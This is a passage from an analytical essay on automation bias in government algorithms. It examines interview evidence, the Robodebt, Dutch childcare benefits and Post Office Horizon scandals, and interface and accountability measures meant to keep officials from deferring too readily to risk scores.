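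Other officials could have a similar blind spot, or a reason to hide their deference. One of the tool's users told Snow that managers had instructed staff not to base decisions solely on it, so anyone who admitted doing so would be admitting they had disobeyed. A judge who admitted deferring to a score might seem to have given up the most important part of the job.

In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), cited by Esthappan, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, but 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% often decided in line with the recommendations without often agreeing with the scores. Some of these judges may have deferred to advice they doubted, while others may have reached the same decision for their own reasons.

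People who build the tools have also described selective use. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who developed or managed machine learning systems for public bodies in five countries. A modeller at a justice ministry said that staff who combine a model's output with professional judgment may use the output only when it matches their intuition. This account doesn't rely on officials to describe their own behaviour honestly, but a modeller may be too quick to blame staff for ignoring a model that isn't very useful.

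Officials sometimes use or ignore a tool for reasons that have little to do with accuracy or blame. The former head of a national policing programme told Veale and colleagues that motorcycle officers were happy to follow the system's directions from one high-risk area to the next, because they had joined to catch criminals. Helicopter pilots disliked similar guidance because they were used to choosing their own route.

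For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing. Judges who never looked at its scores can't have been using them for protection. Pruss attributes the judges' disregard for the tool to how the courts were organised, not to distrust.

### How common is it?

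These interviews establish that some officials use scores to justify decisions, but not how many do, because the researchers interviewed few people and did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, finding deference in one person out of 13 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 36%. Judge Hall's admission is good evidence of a motive, but we can't infer much from it about how often that motive decides a case.

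Esthappan suggests using courtroom transcripts to measure how scores affect decisions. Researchers could also count how often judges cite a score aloud before and after an election or scandal, only in cases where the judge agreed with it. If judges cited scores more often afterwards but their decisions stayed the same, they would probably be using the scores to justify their decisions without relying on the algorithm more. If their decisions also moved towards the scores in both lenient and harsh cases, link 3 would have much stronger support.

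The officials most relevant to the spiral may be the hardest to interview. Snow had trouble recruiting participants partly because British local authorities were under intense media scrutiny over algorithms in children's services. If the agencies under most suspicion were the least willing to take part, the interviews could miss the defensive behaviour expected in the spiral.

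## Three public failures: Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and Post Office Horizon

Agencies under suspicion can refuse to talk to researchers, but a royal commission or a court can make them hand over emails and legal advice. Official investigators obtained such records in three scandals, so we can follow what officials did over several years as complaints grew. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money from benefit recipients who often owed nothing. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated families as fraudsters and made them repay their childcare benefits. In the UK, the state-owned Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls.

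Only the Dutch case involved a model that learned from data, but in all three cases the institution acted on computer outputs that people disputed. If the spiral of mistrust occurred in these cases, trust would have fallen first, and the institution would then have relied on its system more.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disputes | Staff in early 2016, the public in late 2016 | Parents from 2014 | Branch managers from about 2000 |
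| Measured fall in public trust | No clear fall | A fall in 2021, with several possible causes | None known while prosecutions continued |
| Reliance after the dispute | Less automation, but the same faulty method | Much the same until 2020 | The same until 2013, then few prosecutions |
| What ended the practice | Lawsuits and government legal advice | Press, members of parliament and a change in court rulings | Legal advice, then a High Court judgment |

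### How Robodebt created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for the whole year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services (DHS) used income averaging, dividing the yearly figure by the number of fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports earning no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the system treats her as earning $1,000 in each. In this example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

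| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe $5,850, although she owes nothing.

DHS asked people to explain the difference between the two figures. It billed those who could not, and people who did not reply could also end up with a debt. About 60% of people in a 2015 pilot did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the later Royal Commission's findings.

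Income averaging works if someone earns the same amount all year. Officials seldom used it before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement. Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people who don't work standard full-time hours. It is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

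DHS had evidence of the problem before Robodebt began. In 2014, its analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits law, also advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government claimed at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government collected about $751 million of this.

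### What DHS changed after the outcry

Staff disputed the debts before the public did. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and others in early 2016 that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. DHS launched the online version that July. By the end of the year, the press and welfare groups were criticising it heavily.

The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Ministers defended it instead. The commission found that the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

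While the government defended the scheme in public, DHS made it less automatic. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that DHS paused the online system in January 2017 and resumed it after an Ombudsman investigation ended in April. From February to August, DHS also suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review. It added a manual step before any averaged debt, and brought in many temporary staff because the online process had failed.

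About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, while under the revised process about 52% of the people who received a letter ended up with a debt. The drop suggests that DHS had become less ready to turn a mismatch into a debt, although it may also have been writing to different kinds of people. The more serious errors were among the early letters that led to a debt, where people received bills for the wrong amount, though critics called the other 20% the scheme's error rate.

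DHS kept using averaging, applying it to between 52% and 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20. Without a comparable figure for 2016, we can't tell whether this share had risen or fallen. The government also toughened debt collection. In 2018 it extended interest charges, and a new minister approved a plan to stop some debtors from leaving the country, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure."

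Robodebt therefore gives only weak support to link 3. Under public pressure, DHS relied less on automation, but it kept the faulty calculation and pursued people harder for the debts it produced.

### Officials who protected the system

Some senior officials in Australia tried to protect Robodebt by keeping evidence against it from the people who could have stopped it, rather than using the system to protect their own reputations.

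In January 2017, the acting head of DHS asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, had staff stop working on the request because she was concerned the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. DHS also hired the consultancy PwC, whose nearly finished report criticised the scheme. According to the commission, Campbell decided PwC should not deliver it.

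DSS meanwhile obtained new advice from one of the lawyers behind the 2014 opinion, who now wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The commission found that she had been under pressure from a colleague and that the new advice was wrong. DSS at first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then sent both pieces of advice with a false explanation that DHS had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns.

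The Ombudsman gave substantial weight to DSS's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and his April 2017 report did not properly examine whether it was. Public complaints had helped bring about the investigation, but both departments used the report to answer critics, and it gave them a better defence than they had before.

This shows that criticism can make officials defensive, as the spiral requires. But these officials were defending a policy, and they did not decide individual cases. They already had the 2014 advice, so excessive faith in a computer is a poor explanation for what they did.

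The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading DSS officers in 2015, while the government was preparing the scheme for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences.

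### Tribunal rulings that corrected one debt at a time

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told DHS to recalculate the debt in that case using fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

DHS did not appeal. The manager responsible for appeals later accepted that this amounted to admitting the ruling was correct, but DHS kept averaging other people's incomes. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with averaged debts and 114 in which it accepted averaging.

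DHS therefore lost about four in five appeals. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so we can't apply that rate to every debt. The small number of appeals matters more, because with roughly one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt, even a tribunal that always ruled correctly would have helped very few of them.

The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them. If DHS had appealed, the cases would have moved to a higher level and become public. One DHS lawyer noted in 2018 that an appeal would bring the question of legality into the open. Link 1 depends on people finding out about a disputed output, but here the agency could settle a dispute without many people hearing of it.

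The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the appeals manager told the Royal Commission her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions each year. Her point about the volume is fair, but in April 2017 she had sent the department's chief lawyer summaries of the Robodebt cases, so someone had already identified the relevant decisions.

### The end of Robodebt, and the cost

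Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt five days after she filed, and the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. But the lawsuits forced it to seek better advice. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, advised that the method was unlawful. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, and it closed the scheme in June 2020.

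The government had expected to save $4.77 billion. The Royal Commission estimated the actual savings at $406 million and the costs at $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

The first class action settled in 2021 for about $112 million. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and recipients used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim never went to trial. In June 2026, Beach set aside the court's approval of the first settlement and approved a further $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. This could bring the scheme's net cost to about $1.1 billion.

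About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the compensation, according to SBS. Those who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any further loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme closed.

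The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent law on automated decisions, a body to audit them, and the publication of important tribunal rulings. The Australian Government, which counts 56 recommendations, accepted all of them at least in principle.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had made the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. But that same month, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions, which she described as "increasingly urgent" in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026).

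### The Dutch recovery rules

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and works out afterwards how much each family was entitled to. Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit from parents who failed to prove they had paid their full share.

In a hypothetical example, childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000. The mother should pay the remaining €2,000, but she has receipts for only €1,500 of it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she must repay the full €10,000. Under a proportional rule, she would keep about €9,583, because she can prove €11,500 of the €12,000 in costs, and repay about €417.

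This rule did not come from the algorithm, and it would have cost her €10,000 even if an official had picked her file at random. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so parents could not rely on the courts to soften it. If the authority decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

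### What Dutch officials could see about a flag

From 2013 to 2020, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model trained on earlier correct and incorrect childcare benefit applications. The model gave each new application a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that, for a time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

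In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials who reviewed these files received no information about why an application had scored highly. Students in the flight simulator experiment could check the automated aid against a gauge, but the Dutch officials had nothing comparable. They could only search the file for something wrong, and a missing receipt might then seem to confirm the high score.

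This could easily lead to automation bias, but the design of the process does not prove that it did. We would also need to know how often officials cleared flagged families, and whether they were more lenient about the same gap in the paperwork when there was no flag.

The roles of the model and the recovery rule are easier to separate. A family's expected loss is

chance of a check × chance that the check finds a gap × amount reclaimed

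The model mainly affected which families were checked. The recovery rule determined how much they had to repay, and in the example above a proportional rule would reduce that amount by 96% without any change to the model. A fairer model would have spread the checks differently, but the families it selected could still have faced ruinous bills.

### How the Dutch dispute grew

The first major dispute arose from human suspicion. An anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and in 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of parents who used it. In March 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 of these families that August. Palmen's memo did not become public until 2020.

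The authority stopped using the nationality indicator in 2018 but kept the model for about three years after the Ombudsman's report. This looks more like persistence than growing reliance. Newspapers, broadcasters and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the dispute until the Council of State changed its position. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called what had happened an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. Afterwards, Dutch civil servants in the experiment were less inclined to follow algorithmic advice than consultants' advice.

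Distrust may have played a larger part at the beginning. In 2013, Dutch television reported that gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded stricter checks. The incentive model predicts that benefits officials will rely more on a system's flags when the public is angry about fraud, as it was here. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded in its report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law in a hardened political climate.

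It is much less clear that the anger over fraud produced the model. Members of parliament asked for one last attempt to reconstruct how the model came about, according to a letter from DG Toeslagen (2025), the finance ministry's benefits department. The model also began operating in the same year as the television reports, so officials must have planned at least some of it before the reports aired.

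### How Horizon shortfalls became prosecutions

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. The Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999 to record their transactions. A shortfall could become a criminal case in five steps:

1. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have.
2. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted what was actually there.
3. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually treated the subpostmaster as liable for the difference.
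4. Some subpostmasters paid it themselves, while others entered false figures so that they could close the accounts and keep trading.
5. The Post Office's own investigators treated the shortfall as evidence of theft, or the false figures as evidence of false accounting, and its lawyers prosecuted.

A Horizon fault discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland shows how money could seem to disappear. The screen froze while a subpostmaster was confirming a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each further press of "enter" recorded the delivery again, until Horizon had counted it four times. Horizon then recorded £32,000 as received, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

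The fourth step was particularly damaging because someone who had stolen nothing could become guilty of false accounting by trying to cope with a software error. The Post Office could then offer to drop a theft charge in return for a guilty plea to the lesser offence, and the resulting conviction made Horizon look reliable.

### How the Post Office defended Horizon

Subpostmasters disputed shortfalls from about 2000, but helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having problems, which kept them from discovering a pattern. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009. In an internal report the next year, the Post Office defended Horizon and warned that it might have to disclose any independent review in court.

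The Post Office eventually brought in independent investigators, who reported in 2013 that they had found defects in Horizon. A barrister then advised it that its expert witness, an engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Prosecutions based on Horizon nearly stopped, but the Post Office did not give people it had already convicted the information they needed to appeal. It kept insisting publicly that Horizon was sound, and for years denied that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could alter branch accounts remotely.

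The Post Office relied on Horizon less in court after 2013, without admitting why. More than 500 subpostmasters sued it, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

### The presumption that computers work properly

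English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors who wanted to use computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this rule changed because prosecutions could fail on a technicality. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed. Courts now presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted based on Horizon's figures.

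The presumption differs from automation bias because a court can drop it as soon as somebody produces evidence of a fault. The Bentham's Gaze article *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* discusses how difficult this is for the person disputing the computer. Subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault but saw only their branch's screens and printouts, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs.

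In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Its announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, acknowledged that Horizon had shown the presumption to be flawed. But BCS, the professional body for computing, quotes the ministry as blaming the wrongful convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". A different presumption might not prevent such failures.

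A requirement to prove that Horizon was reliable would have led courts to ask for its error records in every case, even when the defendant did not know what to ask for. The Post Office would also have gained less by staying silent. The ministry is right that a dishonest prosecutor could still make false statements under a stricter rule. Such a rule would also slow trials, especially if it covered ordinary text messages as well as specialised software.

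The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when peers raised it again and discussed making changes through the procedural rules for criminal and civil courts (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

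### Did public trust fall?

People caught up in these scandals often lost faith in the state. Robodebt recipients described this to the Royal Commission. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the Dutch parliamentary inquiry, said that nobody could repair some victims' trust in the branches of the state. These accounts are convincing about the people concerned, but nobody had measured their trust beforehand.

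National surveys provide the earlier measurements but little evidence about causes. The Australian Election Study surveys voters after each federal election. The share who thought people in government could be trusted was 26% in 2016, around the time the online system began, and 25% in 2019, a few months before averaging ended. The figure had been 43% in 2007, so most of the decline had happened by 2016.

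This does not mean that Robodebt had no effect on trust. The 433,000 people with unlawful debts were equal to about 2.6% of the 16.4 million people on the electoral roll. If 26% of them had trusted the government before and none did afterwards, the national figure would fall by only

0.026 × 26 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

A survey of two thousand people could not reliably detect such a change, though a survey of benefit recipients might have detected it if it had begun before 2016.

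Dutch trust in government fell in 2021, after the cabinet resigned. But it had risen unusually high early in the pandemic, and the country also went through a curfew, riots and exceptionally long negotiations over a new government that year. The childcare scandal probably contributed, but national averages can't show how much.

Most of the public learned about the Horizon scandal from a television drama in January 2024, long after the Post Office had stopped prosecuting people over Horizon shortfalls. A general loss of public trust therefore cannot explain why the Post Office relied on the software for so long. The pressure on it came from subpostmasters, journalists and a few members of parliament, whose complaints threatened its reputation and the convictions it had won.

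### Automation bias and the other causes

A persistent error can look like automation bias from outside even when the people responsible know about it. The table separates four possible causes.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Little evidence | Possible when staff reviewed flagged files | Likely among some investigators and courts |
| Money or fraud targets | Strong pressure for budget savings | Strong pressure to stop fraud | Interest in recovering branch losses |
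| Legal error | Averages used as proof of debt | All-or-nothing recovery | Subpostmasters treated as liable without proof of fault |
| Concealment | Legal advice withheld from the Ombudsman | Internal legal advice kept from the public | Bugs not disclosed to defendants |

In Robodebt, the online system at first produced debts without a human deciding each case, so there was often no official who could defer to it. Automation still mattered because it let DHS send far more demands than staff could have prepared by hand, but a clerk who averaged incomes with a calculator would have made the same mistake. Pressure for savings helps explain why DHS did not stop. The Royal Commission found that stopping was never an option while officials were trying to deliver the promised savings.

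Of the three cases, Horizon best fits automation bias, at least in the early years. An investigator who found a shortfall and no other sign of theft had some reason to doubt the software, especially if the subpostmaster had called the helpline repeatedly. Many seem not to have looked into that possibility. Automation bias explains less of what senior staff and lawyers did as they learned about the bugs, and hardly any of it after the barrister's warning in 2013.

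Inquiries are also better at finding concealment than automation bias. An official who withholds legal advice leaves emails, drafts and witnesses, while one who accepts a flag without opening the file may leave only a completed case. Deceit could therefore be prominent in these investigations partly because it is easier to find, and partly because investigators had to establish who was responsible.

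The three institutions continued to produce disputed outputs because they kept a bad rule or a faulty program and resisted scrutiny of it. These cases show that errors can persist without any increase in reliance, which completes link 4 of the feedback model without link 3.

### Disputes that never became scandals

These cases have a serious selection problem. A dispute rarely becomes a disaster that gets an inquiry unless the institution persists with its mistake, so it is unsurprising that the institutions persisted in all three.

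Suppose people dispute the outputs of 100 government systems. The agency fixes the problem within months in 90 cases and defends the system for years in the other ten. Three of those ten become national scandals and get a full inquiry. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that agencies always defend their systems, although only one in ten did in this example.

HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries, which it began to correct within weeks, came close to being one of the 90. We know the details mainly because the National Audit Office investigated, and most quick corrections probably get no such attention. The more than 60 cancelled or paused projects that Parviainen and colleagues mention are a useful counterweight, but they aren't representative either, since an agency may repair a system without cancelling it.

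In a fairer test, researchers would choose the systems before knowing which ones would end in an inquiry. They could list every automated system that an ombudsman received complaints about in a given year, then record over the next five years whether the agency changed each system, how often staff overrode it and whether new disputes followed.

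## Design choices and rules meant to interrupt the cycle

An agency that wants to interrupt the cycle can change what officials see on the screen, what they expect to be blamed for, or what people can do about a wrong decision. The table groups the measures in that order. Researchers have tested few of them on officials deciding real cases.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
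| Recording a human judgment first | Laboratory experiments, and recordings from one agency | Time, and staff may ignore good advice |
| Prompts that force reflection | Laboratory experiments with mixed results | Frustration |
| Showing uncertainty | Recordings from one agency, where staff made little use of it | More to interpret |
| Showing a prediction without a recommendation | Field trials and court data, but no direct comparison in one agency | Staff must choose their own threshold |
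| Planting known errors | Plausible | Extra cases to review |
| Reviewing officials' reasoning | Flight simulators: it helped students but not professional pilots | Supervisors' time |
| Protecting reasoned overrides | Plausible | Some bad overrides go unpunished |
| Counting needless interventions | Plausible | Regular audits |
| Notice and usable explanations | Survey experiments on notice | Staff time, and some disclosure of methods |
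| Independent appeal | Real cases, where it corrected some errors | The burden falls on claimants |
| Pausing a system | One agency's experience, with no comparison group | Some fraud continues |
| Public registers | Plausible | Entries can mislead |

### Deciding before seeing the flag

A benefits system could hide its flag until an officer has read the file and entered a provisional decision. The officer could then change the decision after seeing the flag, and the system would record both decisions. This is a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick acceptance of advice so that people think for themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it took forms such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

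Keeping both the officer's first and final answers would let the agency measure over-reliance, which an agreement rate can't reveal. Suppose an audit finds that the system gave wrong advice in 20 of an officer's 200 cases, and that the officer's first answer was right in 16 of those 20. If the officer switched to the wrong answer in four of those 16, the officer abandoned a quarter of those correct answers after seeing the advice.

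According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation in AI conversations, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and none of the three forcing functions tested reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations. The failure was clearest among participants low in "need for cognition", or enjoyment of effortful thinking, so forcing functions may help least the people who most need them. The experiment did not test decisions about benefits or bail.

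The closest evidence from officials comes from Douglas County, where child welfare staff discussed each report before opening the score. Eiermann and colleagues found that staff were then unlikely to change their decisions to match it. This protects families from a wrong score but may also limit the benefit of a correct one.

The method is harder to use when the flag is the reason the officer has the file. Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit applications presumably knew that a high score had sent the file to them. To hide which files were flagged, an agency would have to mix in unflagged ones. Adding one unflagged file for every four flagged ones would increase the work by 25%, but officers would also find cases the system had missed.

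People can also form their own view and still move too far towards the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, measured how far people shifted their estimates towards an AI's. It treats a shift of about 50% towards outside advice as reasonable, so someone who estimates 20 and sees an AI estimate of 60 should end up at about 40. The average shift was larger. Time pressure increased it further, while more experienced practitioners seemed to shift less.

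Smaller caseloads might therefore help as much as a better screen. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time. This is expensive, and many agencies automate to employ fewer people.

### Prompts and explanations

Before the officer accepts a flag, a prompt could ask for one reason it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier research in which this kind of prompt significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Officials who see the same prompt 50 times a day may start pasting in the same answer. Kentucky judges could satisfy a similar requirement by writing "flight risk". An agency could limit the problem by showing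 the prompt only when accepting a flag would cut off someone's income.

Explanations of the AI's recommendations are less reliable as a safeguard. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

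This result suggests how to write an explanation for a Child Benefit officer. A paragraph about the claimant's "unusual travel pattern" saves no work, because the officer still has to find out where she lives. An officer who reads "No return flight found; payroll record not checked" can see what to check next. That helps only if the officer can check the payroll record, which HMRC thought too complicated for its temporary staff. The result may also explain why a one-sentence explanation made no significant difference to Dutch police officers. The robbers were imaginary, so the officers could not check where they had gone.

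These experiments may overstate automation bias because of who usually takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that suited their jobs. Three studies did find bias among experts doing realistic work, but their evidence was much weaker. A safeguard that helps online workers may therefore have less bias to correct among officials, though thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter and experts taking part in research may have more time than caseworkers.

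### Showing a prediction without a recommendation

An agency can show staff the estimated risk and leave the choice of action to them. In Grimon and Mills's child protection trial, social workers saw a score from 1 to 20 with no instruction, and children suffered fewer injuries. This is the best evidence for any of the interface choices because the participants were officials working on real cases.

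Grimon and Mills also used the trial data to examine whether the county should have required an investigation for the highest scores. Workers in the control group, who could not see the scores, screened out some high-scoring children who later suffered significant harm. A mandatory rule might have helped those children. But when workers could see the score, the children they screened out despite a score of 20 suffered only 0.1 standard deviations more harm than the control group average. Workers had already achieved much of the possible improvement by using the score as they saw fit, so a mandatory rule would have brought modest gains and more investigations.

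This result is a calculation, since the county never tried the rule. The trial also compared a score with no score, so it can't show how workers would have responded to a score with a recommendation. The Kentucky court data come closer to comparing scores with and without recommendations, but the recommendations there favoured leniency, so removing them might have sent more people back to money bail. A prediction without a recommendation can also create pressure, as it seems to have done for Swiss caseworkers whose clients were "supposed" to find work quickly.

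Agencies can also show how uncertain a prediction is. The Douglas County tool displayed the probability behind each score, but staff seem to have made little use of it. Displaying a probability may achieve little unless the agency also discusses what staff should do with it.

Two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, and a probability doesn't show this kind of uncertainty. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, proposes a measure called algorithmic sensitivity, which is whether a different score would change the decision about the same person. An agency could test for this by showing two groups of officers the same old files with different scores. If the groups reached different decisions, the officers would be passing the model's arbitrary variation on to claimants. The agency wouldn't need to know which decisions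 were right to run this test.

### Planting errors to test vigilance

Most agencies don't know how many wrong flags their staff catch, because they don't know which flags are wrong. An agency could find out by adding cases with deliberate errors to the ordinary workload and blocking any decisions on those cases from taking effect. The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of this test. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, but it sets no pass mark.

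If an officer catches 27 of 30 planted errors, the officer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. Combining the results of 20 officers would give a much more precise estimate of the office's average.

If an agency plants too many errors, the test will overstate how alert officers normally are. For example, if 2% of real flags are wrong and the agency plants errors in another 10%, officers will learn to expect mistakes. The extra alertness might be worth having, but if managers use the results to punish individuals, the test will give officers another reason to act defensively.

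### Changing what officials fear

Interface changes do little when an official notices that a flag is wrong but follows it anyway. In that case, the agency has to change what happens to officials who disagree with the system.

Some agencies, including the Home Office, make staff justify disagreeing with a system but not agreeing with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a similar problem with Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers. Caseworkers who depart from its recommendation may have to write a justification report, and quality assurance staff check whether the departure was justified.

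Overrides are worth checking, since most bail judges in one American city made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the mechanisms that researchers still need to evaluate. But requiring these only for overrides leaves acceptances unchecked. A supervisor could instead review one decision in 20, chosen at random from acceptances and overrides alike, before anyone knows how the case turned out, and ask whether the officer had looked at the available evidence. The agency would have to check the file as well as the written explanation, because officials, like the pilots in the simulator, may misremember what they saw.

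An agency could also promise not to discipline anyone for an override that the evidence supported at the time. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this removes Δ, the extra blame for a failure that follows an override. The model also shows the limits of such a promise. Suppose a needless detention costs the judge 2, a release that goes wrong costs 8, and releasing someone against the algorithm's advice adds another 2 if it goes wrong. The judge will then release a defendant against that advice if the risk is no higher than

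2 / (2 + 8 + 2) ≈ 17%

| Change | Highest risk at which the judge would release |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Protect overrides, so the extra blame is 0 | 20% |
| Count needless detentions, so each costs the judge 4 | 29% |
| Both | 33% |

In this invented example, counting needless detentions changes more decisions than protecting overrides does, because the judge was afraid of releasing people whatever the algorithm advised, and its advice added only a little to that fear. Either change would also lead to more releases that go wrong, so the agency has to decide how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one such release.

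The harm from needless intervention is easier to count in some services than in others. A benefits agency can record how many suspensions it reversed and how many days each family went without money. A court would need estimates like those in the bail studies. An agency should also count the cases where it should have intervened but didn't. If a benefits office measured only wrongful suspensions, its staff would have a reason to dismiss correct flags.

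Protection for front-line staff also depends on who else is responsible. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that staff usually have no say in whether to adopt a system, yet they remain responsible for the decisions and their managers expect them to work faster. Adensamer and colleagues warn of a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody clearly answers for part of the process. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed guidelines and an online tool called Vera that help an organisation record who chooses the system, who tests it and who answers for its errors. Doing this before the launch would make it harder to put all the blame on a caseworker later, but it is not known whether it makes caseworkers less defensive.

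### Helping people to dispute a decision

People can't challenge an automated decision if they don't know about it. Notice also made decisions seem more legitimate in Waldman and Martin's survey.

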